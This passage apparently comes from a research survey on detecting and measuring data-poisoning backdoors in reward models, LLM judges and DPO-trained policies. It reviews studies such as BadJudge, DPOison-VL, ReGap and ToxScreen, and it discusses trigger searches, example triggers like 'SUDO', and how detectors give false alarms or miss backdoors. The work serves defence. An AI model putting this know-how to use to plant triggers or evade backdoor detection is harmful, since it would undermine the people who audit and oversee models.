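The ordinary margin, which is based on human labels, then measures a side effect. The same change works for attacks with other goals. In a version without a trigger, Wang and colleagues aimed for an excited tone, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. An evaluator could test a reward model for that bias by adding an exclamation mark to one answer and measuring the boost, as with "GOOD!".

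Clean accuracy didn't reflect all of the damage. On prompts without the trigger, both poisoned reward models agreed with people slightly more often than the unpoisoned one did, but the policies trained on them gave harmful answers to 14.3% and 19.6% of those prompts, compared with 8.5% for the unpoisoned policy. Wang and colleagues observe that a reward model with higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a safer policy. Each result appears to come from one training run, so some of this increase could be due to chance.

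The reward-model results also failed to predict which attack would change the policy. On "How" questions, random swaps raised the reward model's preference for longer answers by 25.7 points, and the policy's answers grew by 1.8 tokens. RankPoison raised the preference by 31.9 points, and the policy's answers grew by 15.6 tokens. One possible reason is that RankPoison's pairs had larger differences in length, which taught the reward model to give higher rewards to very long answers. That effect would appear in the size of the target margin but not in the share of rankings.

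### A topic or a tone

Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack still used the word "SUDO". If the topic itself is the trigger, the evaluator has nothing to add to a prompt. They could compare the suspect reward model with an unpoisoned one on an ordinary test set, but the unaffected pairs would dilute the result. Suppose that both models have a clean accuracy of a, and that the suspect model inverts every ranking on a topic that makes up a share s of the test set. Then

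overall accuracy = (1 − s) × a + s × (1 − a)

If a is 74% and s is 5%, accuracy is 0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 26%, or 71.6%, so a complete backdoor lowers it by only 2.4 points. This drop would not stand out, because two equally good models could differ by about 2.6 points by chance if each were tested on 2,200 pairs and their errors were independent. The average margin would shrink by only a tenth.

The effect is clear on the 110 pairs in the same test set that cover that topic. Accuracy on them falls from 74% to 26%, with a sampling error of about 8 points either way. A few dozen relevant pairs are more useful here than thousands of general ones, but the evaluator has to know which topic to test.

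The "How" results show the same dilution in a real model. Wang and colleagues' overall figures imply that "How" questions made up between a sixth and a fifth of the test pairs. RankPoison lowered safety accuracy on those questions by 10.8 points, but accuracy across the whole test set would fall by less than 2 points.

A tone is harder to test than a topic because it can take so many forms. *GREAT* studies a backdoor that is meant to activate when a request for violence comes with an expression of anger. It uses GPT-4.1 to generate 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing, then poisons Anthropic's preference data and trains policies with DPO. It measures how often the policy gives a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. The table shows the results at 10% poisoning.

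| Policy | Triggers in the poisoned data | Harmful with those triggers | Harmful with unseen angry sentences | Harmful on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | "SUDO" | 81.2% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | One random angry sentence | 81.4% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,000 representative angry sentences | 80.0% | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "SUDO" | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One random angry sentence | 79.8% | 53.3% | 27.8% |
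| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,000 representative angry sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The attacks look about equally strong when tested with the triggers from training. Only testing with unseen sentences can distinguish a policy that learned to respond to anger from one that memorised a phrase. The representative sentences also worked on topics that the training triggers hadn't covered, with an attack success rate of 86.9% on Llama.

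The rates on unseen sentences also need a baseline. The comparison has no unpoisoned policy, but the "SUDO" policies can serve as the baseline. Their poisoned data didn't link anger to harmful answers, yet the Llama version answered 51.2% of the angry, violent requests harmfully. A policy with this much poison probably answers such requests harmfully about that often even without an anger backdoor. Relative to this baseline, the anger backdoor adds about 34 points on Llama and 46 on OPT. Normal prompts would make a poor baseline because they can differ from the test requests in more than tone.

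An evaluator could isolate the backdoor in a reward model by using four kinds of prompt. Suppose the mean margin is 1.2 for calm, ordinary requests and 1.1 for angry, ordinary ones, but 1.5 for calm, violent requests and −1.0 for angry, violent ones. Anger lowers the margin by 0.1 on ordinary requests and by 2.5 on violent ones, so the combination of anger and violence accounts for a drop of 2.4. The evaluator should repeat the calculation on an unpoisoned model, since anger might affect the two kinds of request differently even without a backdoor.

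In these experiments, the angry sentence was separate text attached to the request, so an evaluator could delete it. Real users may express anger throughout a prompt, and the evaluator would then need a calm paraphrase of each one. Someone also has to decide which prompts count as angry. Human checkers agreed that about 97% of a sample of the generated sentences expressed anger. The rest would slightly lower the measured success of a backdoor that responded only to real anger.

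An average over many trigger sentences can hide the fact that a backdoor works with some and fails with others. The evaluator should therefore score the same answer pairs with each sentence and report the spread of results. When computing confidence intervals, they should resample the sentences as well as the pairs.

*GREAT* also tests PPO, but reports only the policy's answers, not the reward model's scores. At 10% poisoning, the attack on Gemma-2B reached 69.2% on unseen sentences, compared with 76.0% under DPO. At 1% poisoning under PPO, Gemma-2B gave harmful answers to 62.5% of requests with "SUDO" and 42.0% of those with angry sentences. The "SUDO" result suggests a working backdoor well below the 5% threshold that Rando and Tramèr judged by eye, though their models were different.

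### Judges that give absolute scores

Some language models act as judges that grade a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, and explain the grade. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in judges of this kind. In their set-up, the attacker also controls a model under evaluation and trains it to write the trigger in every answer. The main test used 80 prompts and judges with 10% of their training data poisoned.

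The attacker wanted either to raise their own model's score or to lower a competitor's. The table gives the results when the trigger was a rare word and the attacker could choose which examples to poison.

| | Attacker's own model | Competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Score the attacker wants | 5 | 1 |
| Average score from the unpoisoned judge | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| Average score from the poisoned judge | 4.90 | 1.04 |
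| Answers with the wanted score, unpoisoned judge | 0% | 68.8% |
| Answers with the wanted score, poisoned judge | 93.8% | 96.2% |

By attack success rate alone, the attack on the competitor looks slightly stronger. But the unpoisoned judge already gave most of the competitor's answers the lowest score, so the backdoor added only 27 points. The average scores give the opposite impression, with a shift of 3.39 in one case and 0.40 in the other. The competitor's score had very little room to fall. Dividing each shift by the largest one possible makes them comparable:

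- attacker's own model: (4.90 − 1.51) / (5 − 1.51) = 97%
- competitor's model: (1.44 − 1.04) / (1.44 − 1) = 91%

On this measure, both backdoors are nearly complete.

The margin between two answers' scores would not capture an attack that uses a trigger to inflate an absolute judge's scores. Raising both answers' scores equally is harmless in an ordinary reward model, but an absolute judge's scores are also used to compare models, so the same increase achieves the attacker's goal. If both answers in a pair contained the trigger and both received a 5, the margin would be zero, and the evaluator might conclude that the trigger had only erased the judge's preferences. The evaluator should instead score the same answer with and without the trigger.

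*BadJudge* states in one place that only the judge changes between the "before" and "after" results, and in another that the model under evaluation changes too. If both change, part of the shift could come from different answers. This is unlikely to matter much, because GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside check, gave the attacker's answers an average score of only 1.61.

Clean accuracy is a weak test of stealth here. Tong and colleagues define it as the share of answers to which the judge and GPT-4o-mini give the same score, and the unpoisoned judge scored only 42.5%. With 80 prompts, the sampling error is about 11 points either way, so we can learn little from the poisoned judge's 45.0%. They also tested a judge that picks the better of two answers, where the backdoor raised the attacker's win rate from 22.5% to 95.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 53.8%. They call this drop slight,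 but a developer would probably notice it, since choosing at random would give about 50%.

### Correct labels and ordinary test inputs

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned preference data without changing a label or a word. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and trained them with DPO, so the experiments had no separate reward model. They changed the training images in ways that are hard for people to see, and the preferred answer in every poisoned pair was still the correct one. After training, the model gave wrong answers about ordinary images of one kind. It called Donald Trump Joe Biden, or red cars blue, or red traffic lights green.

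The attack doesn't require adding anything to the test images, so the evaluator can't compare inputs with and without a trigger and has to compare models trained on different versions of the data. Jian and Yang did this with Qwen3-VL-2B, using 200 test images for each task and averaging over three training runs.

| Preference data | Trump as Biden, 2% poison | Red car as blue, 5% poison | Red light as green, 2% poison |
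|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise in the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Crafted changes, random choice of pairs | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Crafted changes, pairs chosen by predicted effect | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped labels, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Random noise serves as the equivalent of a control string, and it had almost no effect. Jian and Yang's attack looks about as effective as label swapping on all three tasks. They point out that it beat label swapping on the car task, but the difference is 2.5 points, and the sampling error for 200 images is more than 6 points either way.

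The attack barely changed scores on general benchmarks because, as with a poisoned topic, the affected inputs make up only a small share of the test. In the traffic-light task, accuracy on GQA, a broad set of questions about images, fell from 57.6% to 56.9%, while the model misread 98% of red lights. Clean accuracy didn't reveal the attack either, because Jian and Yang measured it on images the attack didn't target, such as green lights.

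Their attack also directly uses a preference margin, defined as the policy's average log-probability per token for the correct answer minus that for the attacker's answer. They use the model's gradients to estimate how much one training step on each poisoned pair would reduce this margin. On the car task, the estimates closely matched the changes measured after a single step. Training on the pairs with the largest estimated reductions also gave the lowest margins through three passes of DPO.

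The margin understated the attack's effect on behaviour. After two passes, the average margin on the car task had only fallen close to zero, which would suggest that the model was undecided. But in the main experiment, also with two passes, the model called 66.5% of the red cars blue. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the margins instead overstated the effect. They reversed almost completely, but the policies rarely behaved as the attacker wanted.

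The choice of answers probably explains part of the gap. The attacker's answers were full descriptions the model had written for other images. One sample describes a blue car with a pink surfboard on its roof. For a photo of a red car without a surfboard, that description would still be improbable even if the model had learned to call the car blue. The margins also came from the images used to craft the attack, while the success rate came from new ones. An evaluator could get a cleaner margin by comparing two answers that differ only in colour.

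### Comparing what the attacks cost

Each study used its own poisoning rate, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which attack design is stronger. A fair comparison needs a common measure of attacker effort, but the obvious measures rank the attacks differently. The table lists four attacks, starting with the random attack that first produced a visible backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's policies.

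| Attack | Poisoned share | Approximate number | Labels changed | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, "SUDO" in the prompt | 5% | 2,130 pairs | All | Control of the prompt text |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | 5% | 16,500 pairs | All | Access to the whole dataset |
| Tong and colleagues, inflated scores | 1% | 1,000 examples | All | A free choice of examples, and control of the answers under evaluation |
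| Jian and Yang, traffic lights | 2% | 250 pairs | None | Control of the images, and the starting model's weights |

The two attacks that poison 5% of the data differ almost eightfold in the number of pairs they poison, because one dataset is much larger. The percentage is a better measure for an attacker who supplies a fixed proportion of the data, while the number is better for one who has to label each pair by hand. Counting changed labels would put the effort of the attack on traffic lights at zero, even though it needs the model's weights and a lengthy calculation.

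The smallest number of label swaps that would reverse a preference is a more basic measure of the effort an attack takes. As a simplified example, suppose a dataset has 100 honest pairs of one kind, and people preferred the good answer in a share w of them. Each swap moves one vote from the good answer to the bad one, so the best-fitting margin turns negative after more than 100 × (w − 0.5) swaps. That takes 41 swaps if people preferred the good answer 90% of the time, and 11 if they preferred it 60% of the time.

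Reversing a ranking with few swaps also leaves only a small margin. After 11 swaps on the evenly split pairs, the margin is only about −0.04. Reaching −2.2, the exact inverse of a nine-to-one preference, would take 50 swaps on those pairs and 80 on the ones where people agreed. The policy would barely respond to such small margins, so counting reversed rankings would overstate how much an attacker gains by targeting the evenly split pairs.

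The calculation also shows why an invented word needs fewer poisoned pairs to work as a trigger than a common word does. No clean pair contains "SUDO", so no clean labels counteract the poisoned ones. "How" questions made up less than a quarter of the training data in *RLHFPoison*, so swapping 5% of all the labels meant swapping at least a fifth of the labels on those questions. The reward model's preference for longer answers rose by 26 to 32 points, roughly in proportion to the share of labels swapped. A weak result with a common trigger may therefore mean only that clean pairs containing the trigger outnumbered the poisoned ones.

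The fairest test is to choose an effect in advance, such as harmful answers to half of the triggered prompts, and find the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack achieves it. Comparing attacks at a single rate can mislead, because two attacks that both succeed 98% of the time when 2% of the data is poisoned might have very different success rates at 0.5%. The evaluator would have to train several models at each rate, using the same starting model and the same clean data.

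The measurement has to suit the design. The table lists the comparison that works for each design and what that comparison can still miss.

| Design | Comparison to make | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inside one answer | Score the same answer with the trigger, with a control string and with neither | Whether the policy will ever write the trigger |
| Common word, with a goal such as length | Compare the change in the target margin on triggered prompts with the change on other prompts, using an unpoisoned model as the starting point | Harm to the policy that leaves the reward model's rankings intact |
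| Topic or tone | Measure accuracy and margins within the topic or tone, on examples absent from the poisoned data, in poisoned and unpoisoned models | Topics and tones that nobody tests separately |
| Judge with absolute scores | Score the same answer with and without the trigger, and divide the shift by the largest one possible | Answers that already have the score the attacker wants |
| Correctly labelled poison, no added trigger | Train one model on the altered data and one on the unaltered data, then compare their answers to the affected inputs | Kinds of input outside the test set |

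## Finding a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a reward model usually doesn't know what trigger to test. They can still look for a backdoor, but "detection" can mean three different tasks, and a method that works for one may not work for the others.

| Task | What the evaluator starts with | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a known trigger | The reward model, the trigger and a set of test pairs | How strongly the trigger acts |
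| Recognising triggered inputs | The reward model and a stream of inputs, some of which may contain a trigger | Whether one particular input activates a backdoor |
| Deciding whether a model has a backdoor | The reward model and some clean pairs | Whether any trigger exists |

Clean accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a known trigger acts, because it barely changed as the backdoor grew stronger in Rando and Tramèr's models. It is an average over a whole test set, so it can't be used to flag a single suspicious input. It also can't be used to identify a poisoned model, because unpoisoned models score about the same.

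Ordinary test data is unlikely to contain the trigger. If one prompt in a million contained it, a test set of 2,200 pairs would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. Even if it did, the resulting error would go unnoticed among the roughly 570 pairs that such a model misranks anyway.

### Recognising triggered pairs

*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, released in May 2026, looks for signs of the trigger inside the reward model instead of in its scores. As a reward model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts those activations into a longer list of numbers called features, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Researchers use it because a feature often corresponds to one recognisable pattern in the text, whereas an activation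 usually mixes several.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model with 10% poisoning. For each answer in a pair, they averaged each feature over the answer's text, then took the absolute difference between the two answers' averages. They trained a small classifier on these differences to tell pairs with "SUDO" in the prompt from clean pairs. Once trained, the classifier needs no human labels, because the absolute difference is the same whichever answer people preferred. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw activations.

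| Test data | Accuracy from raw activations | Accuracy from autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness pairs | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 88.7% | 99.3% |

On the harmlessness pairs, the autoencoder's features worked well, while the raw activations were almost useless. On TruthfulQA, the raw activations gave good results too, so the benefit of the autoencoder depends heavily on the data. The trigger had reversed the ranking in every triggered example, so the results don't cover triggered pairs that kept their order.

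The gap on the harmlessness pairs may also be exaggerated. The researchers trained another classifier on a compressed version of the raw activations and measured how often it rated a triggered pair as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 50%, but this classifier scored 32.7%. One possible cause is the random split between training and test data, which can put the clean version of a pair in the training set and its triggered version in the test set. A classifier that had memorised the clean version would then rate the nearly identical triggered version as clean too. If this happened, it probably also lowered the 54.3% for raw activations. Keeping both versions of each pair in the same set would avoid the problem.

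Even at 92.7% accuracy, most of the classifier's flags would be false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it misclassifies 7.3% of both triggered and clean pairs, and one pair in 1,000 contains the trigger. Among 100,000 pairs, it would flag about 93 of the 100 triggered pairs and about 7,300 clean ones, so about one flag in 80 would be correct. If 5% of a preference dataset were poisoned, about 40% of the flags would be correct, and an evaluator could look for a word that the flagged pairs have in common. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggered pairs.

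The more serious limit is that the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same trigger. An evaluator who has training pairs containing the trigger already knows it, and could find a fixed word like "SUDO" with a text search. The method would be valuable if a classifier trained on one trigger could recognise another. The researchers didn't test this for backdoors, but they tested similar transfers on an unpoisoned Skywork model. The accuracy of a classifier that recognised warnings and reassurances added to the answers fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the phrases had new wording. For a classifier that recognised paraphrases, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote them.

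Suppressing features can also repair the reward model's rankings. The researchers found the 200 features whose average value rose most when the trigger was present and reduced them almost to zero. This restored 95.1% of the harmlessness rankings that the trigger had reversed, but lost 4.4% of the correct rankings on clean pairs. Suppressing 200 random features did about the same damage to the clean rankings but restored only 14.1% of the reversed ones, so the backdoor's effect seems to depend on the selected features.

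Once again, choosing those features required clean and triggered versions of the same inputs. All the backdoor results come from one 2023 reward model with 10% poisoning, and a weaker backdoor might affect the features less.

### One reversal does not confirm a backdoor

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a short procedure for testing a reward model for a backdoor, but it needs a candidate trigger. The evaluator takes a pair of answers that the model ranks correctly, adds the candidate to the prompt and scores both again. If the ranking reverses, the result is "backdoor confirmed". Otherwise, the model counts as not backdoored for that trigger.

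The first verdict is too strong, because harmless text reverses some rankings in any reward model. If a string reversed 5% of the rankings of a model with no backdoor, an evaluator testing it on 100 pairs would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one reversal (1 − 0.95^100, assuming the pairs are independent). The second verdict is also unreliable when based on one pair, because even a strong backdoor leaves some rankings unchanged.

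The study's results show how common false alarms could be. The table gives the share of correctly ranked harmlessness pairs reversed by two alterations that don't involve a trigger.

| Reward model | Known backdoor | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | No | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | No | 53.2% | 76.0% |
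| Rando and Tramèr's 7B model, 10% poisoning | Yes | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The model with the backdoor was the most stable of the four, so an evaluator who treated general instability as a sign of poisoning would have suspected the other three first. Training on harmlessness data from the same source might explain the poisoned model's stability on these pairs, but it was also the most stable on TruthfulQA, where the two alterations reversed 27.7% and 23.9% of its correct rankings, compared with at least 60% in each of the other models.

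These rates are higher than ordinary paraphrasing would produce, because the researchers selected for reversals. They had a language model rewrite both answers up to 15 times, each time changing the words that most influenced the scores, and stopped as soon as the ranking reversed. Searching for a trigger involves the same kind of selection: an evaluator who tries thousands of strings and keeps the most damaging one will find something that reverses rankings, even if nobody poisoned the model. The most damaging strings therefore need a second test on new answer pairs, alongside control strings.

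### A competition to find planted triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover triggers from five poisoned policies. The organisers had trained each policy, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, on the harmlessness data, with a different trigger and 25% of the data poisoned. For each model, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or fragments of words) that made its answers as harmful as possible.

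The organisers scored each string by adding it to every question in a private test set, letting the poisoned model answer, and averaging the scores that an unpoisoned reward model gave the answers. An entry's total was the sum of its five averages, and lower totals meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no added text and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4, a drop 91% as large as the one the planted triggers caused.

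This scoring doesn't require entrants to find the planted trigger. For one model, the winning team's string had no token in common with the planted trigger but scored −7.1 to the trigger's −5.2, where lower is better. The runner-up found that trigger exactly and so received the worse score. A string that scores well shows that the policy has a dangerous weakness, but not that someone planted it.

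Even random strings made the answers more harmful. On a separate validation set, they lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2, 17% of the way to the planted triggers' total. An evaluator whose only baseline was no added text would have counted this drop as evidence of a backdoor.

The two best entries searched for triggers by comparing the five models' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings change during training, and a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so both teams expected the embeddings of those tokens to differ most between models. The winning team used this comparison to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for each of four models. The comparison requires several models that share a starting point and contain different triggers. Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that an evaluator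 would have such models in practice, and they leave open whether the methods would work at poisoning rates below 25%.

The same comparison might help a developer who has trained several reward models from one language model on different batches of preference data. An evaluator who has only a single downloaded reward model could compare its embeddings with those of the public model it was trained from, if the provider names that model. But ordinary training also changes many embeddings, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5% those of the trigger's tokens might not stand out.

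The competition's scoring method is harder to apply here because it needs a trustworthy reward model, and the reward model being tested may be backdoored. Human labels can replace the trustworthy model. The evaluator adds each candidate trigger to existing labeled pairs and measures triggered accuracy or the mean triggered margin, rather than judging new answers.

### Testing a string through implicit rewards

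An evaluator can also test a candidate trigger on a policy without generating any text. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's implicit reward, which compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under a reference model. The paper's measure, ReGap, is a reward margin equal to the implicit reward of a harmless answer minus that of a harmful one. A value below zero means the policy wrongly ranks the harmful answer above the harmless one.

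They tested ReGap on the five policies from the competition, with the original Llama-2 model as the reference. The shares are approximate.

| Text added to the prompt | Prompts with a wrong ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Triggers planted in the other four models | 40% |
| The model's own trigger | 99% |

The middle row is a useful control because it covers strings that nobody had planted in the model being tested. These strings doubled a model's errors, and in one model some of them caused wrong rankings on more than half the prompts. An evaluator who treated any string with an error rate above 50% as a backdoor trigger would have named the wrong trigger for that model.

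The choice of answers favours the 99% result. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues took the harmful answer from the poisoned policy's own response to the prompt with its true trigger. Averaged over many such answers, the implicit reward is

average of log[π(answer | prompt + trigger) / π_ref(answer | prompt + trigger)]

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Because the answers come from π itself, this average is the KL divergence between the two models on the triggered prompt, which can't be negative. The harmful answers therefore start with an advantage when the true trigger is present. The harmless answers have the same advantage in the first row, because the policy wrote them with no text added. In the middle row, neither answer has it, so the design probably widens the gap between the true trigger and everything else.

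A stricter test would use the same harmful answers for every string, chosen independently of any trigger, such as those in existing human-labelled pairs. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would have to do this anyway. With these answers, a true trigger might cause wrong rankings in fewer than 99% of pairs, but a backdoor this strong would probably still be detectable.

ReGap is easy to apply to a separate reward model. Because the model scores each answer directly, the evaluator needs no reference model, and ReGap becomes the ordinary triggered margin. The percentages don't carry over, because they describe policies after PPO, and a policy's implicit rewards can differ from the scores of the reward model that trained it.

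### When ordinary words look more suspicious than the trigger

If a backdoor produces extreme confidence, an evaluator could search for the string with the most extreme margin and flag the model when that margin passes a threshold. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in language models used as classifiers. In one example, a poisoned model that labels film reviews as positive or negative called a negative review positive every time "Tell me seriously" was added to it.

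Their margin is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the label the attacker wants, averaged over reviews. A value of −1 means the added phrase completely reversed the model's judgement. They searched both the poisoned model and a clean one for three-word phrases that would make the model classify negative reviews as positive.

| Phrase | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Most extreme phrase found in the poisoned model | −0.999 |
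| Most extreme phrase found in the clean model | −0.9967 |
| True trigger in the poisoned model | −0.9883 |

The two extremes are almost the same, so no sensible threshold would separate the models. The true trigger ranked only 1,892nd in the poisoned model, behind many combinations of words such as "beautifully" and "effectively", because praise makes a review look more positive with or without a backdoor.

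The problem arises partly because probabilities can't go beyond 0 and 1, so strong effects get similar values. Reward scores have no such limit. If the two labels' probabilities add up to 1 and every review has the average margin, the three values correspond to log-odds of about 7.6, 6.4 and 5.1. The two models are easier to tell apart on this scale, but the true trigger still scores below the clean model's best phrase, so a reward model's unlimited scale wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

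Li and colleagues correct for natural effects by penalising candidate triggers that move the model's activations for a negative review towards those for real positive reviews. A word like "beautifully" does this, while the planted trigger changes the label without doing so. In a search over single words, the penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to second.

The correction also made the search much better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. One set of experiments with short film reviews tested 80 poisoned classifiers and 10 clean ones, and counted a detection only if the method also identified the attacker's target label. Using the margin alone, the search detected none of the poisoned classifiers and flagged all 10 clean ones. The corrected search detected 77 of the 80 and flagged none of the clean ones. However, it missed all 10 poisoned models in a separate test where the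 trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty also counted against a trigger made of praise.

Reward models have their own versions of these misleading words. When the search adds text to one answer, a warning such as "this response may be harmful" can lower the score of a good answer without a backdoor. When it adds text to the prompt, some phrases change which answer is better. If the added text asks for a one-word reply, people may prefer the answer they had rejected, and a sound reward model should reverse its ranking. Whoever runs the search has to exclude such phrases or have people relabel the pairs.

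The correction doesn't transfer directly to reward models, which have no fixed labels and so no obvious natural direction to penalise. An evaluator might try the average difference between the activations for preferred and rejected answers. It isn't known whether a planted trigger would avoid that direction, because poisoned training teaches the reward model to score harmful answers as if they were good. Li and colleagues tested only classifiers with single-token labels and left models that write free text to future work.

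### Ranking thousands of candidates

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler search on language models poisoned with several kinds of backdoor. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled unsafe messages as safe, and others became negative in tone or hostile to a particular person. The evaluator knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean version of the model.

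The search collects about 24,000 strings, adds each one to about 150 prompts and ranks the strings by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the search recovers a trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a harmful string never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

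The researchers put the planted trigger in the pool themselves and tested it in the position it had during training. The experiment therefore shows that ranking can pick out a trigger from many strings, but it doesn't test whether an evaluator could come up with the right string.

A high success rate also means little when most strings succeed. In the Llama-3.1-8B test of refusals, the trigger worked on 97% of prompts, but the median random string worked on 53%. In a safety classifier built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of random strings made the model call unsafe messages safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. In two other models, ordinary strings outscored the trigger, which ranked 23rd and 345th.

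Hughes and colleagues reduce the number of false candidates with a second measurement, which estimates how closely the model's behaviour on a given input depends on its weights. Planted triggers usually weakened that dependence more than other successful strings did. They also argue that a language model that so many strings can jailbreak is itself anomalous, even if nobody finds the trigger. Being easy to disturb would be a misleading sign of a backdoor in reward models, given that the poisoned model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* was harder to disturb than the three without a known backdoor.

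Ordinary benchmarks gave another hint. Average accuracy across four of them stayed within about 2.5% of a matching clean model, but accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by up to 10% in some models. It fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative. An evaluator needs the matching clean model to notice this change, but the search was meant for situations where none is available.

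### Running the search on a reward model

Ranking candidate triggers by their effect should also work well on reward models, and each test would take less compute. Testing 24,000 strings on 150 prompts with a language model means generating 3.6 million answers and judging them all. With a reward model, the evaluator scores two existing answers for each prompt and string, which takes 7.2 million scores but no new text.

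A rough calculation suggests that even a weak backdoor's trigger would stand out from harmless strings. Suppose that harmless strings leave a reward model's accuracy at 74%, much as "SUDO" had almost no effect on the unpoisoned models. With 150 pairs, the standard error is about 3.6 points. If each of 24,000 harmless strings were tested on its own random sample of pairs, the lowest accuracy would be about 60% by chance. In Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 0.5% random poisoning, accuracy with the true trigger was only 42.5%. The search could therefore find a backdoor that is too weak to reach the policy.

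The calculation assumes that strings nobody planted are harmless. In both the competition and the ReGap test, some of these strings could affect a poisoned policy, and some may also affect a reward model. An evaluator can check for this by looking at the whole distribution of accuracies. A string with accuracy far below the rest is much stronger evidence of a planted trigger than the lowest string in a long, smooth tail.

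If the evaluator has an unpoisoned reward model trained in a similar way, they can also test the best candidate strings on it. A string that reverses rankings in both models exploits a weakness they share. If only the suspect model's rankings reverse, that suggests the cause is in its training, although it could still be an accident of the data rather than a backdoor.

The search also has to match the kind of attack. The evaluator has to test each candidate both in the prompt and inside one answer, and rank the candidates inside an answer by how much they raise its score. If the attacker had a goal other than harm, such as longer answers, the evaluator would need to guess that goal and use the target margin for it.

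The hardest part is getting the trigger into the pool. An evaluator can test every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary individually, but there are about a billion possible two-token strings and 33 trillion three-token strings. The evaluator doesn't always need an exact match. In the competition, a string that lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark scored −7.3, almost as low as the full trigger's −7.5. In one ToxScreen model with a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden, the names of other US politicians activated the backdoor on up to 97% of prompts. The evaluator can continue searching from a partial match, but a pool of single tokens may contain nothing close to a trigger that is an unusual phrase, a topic or a tone.
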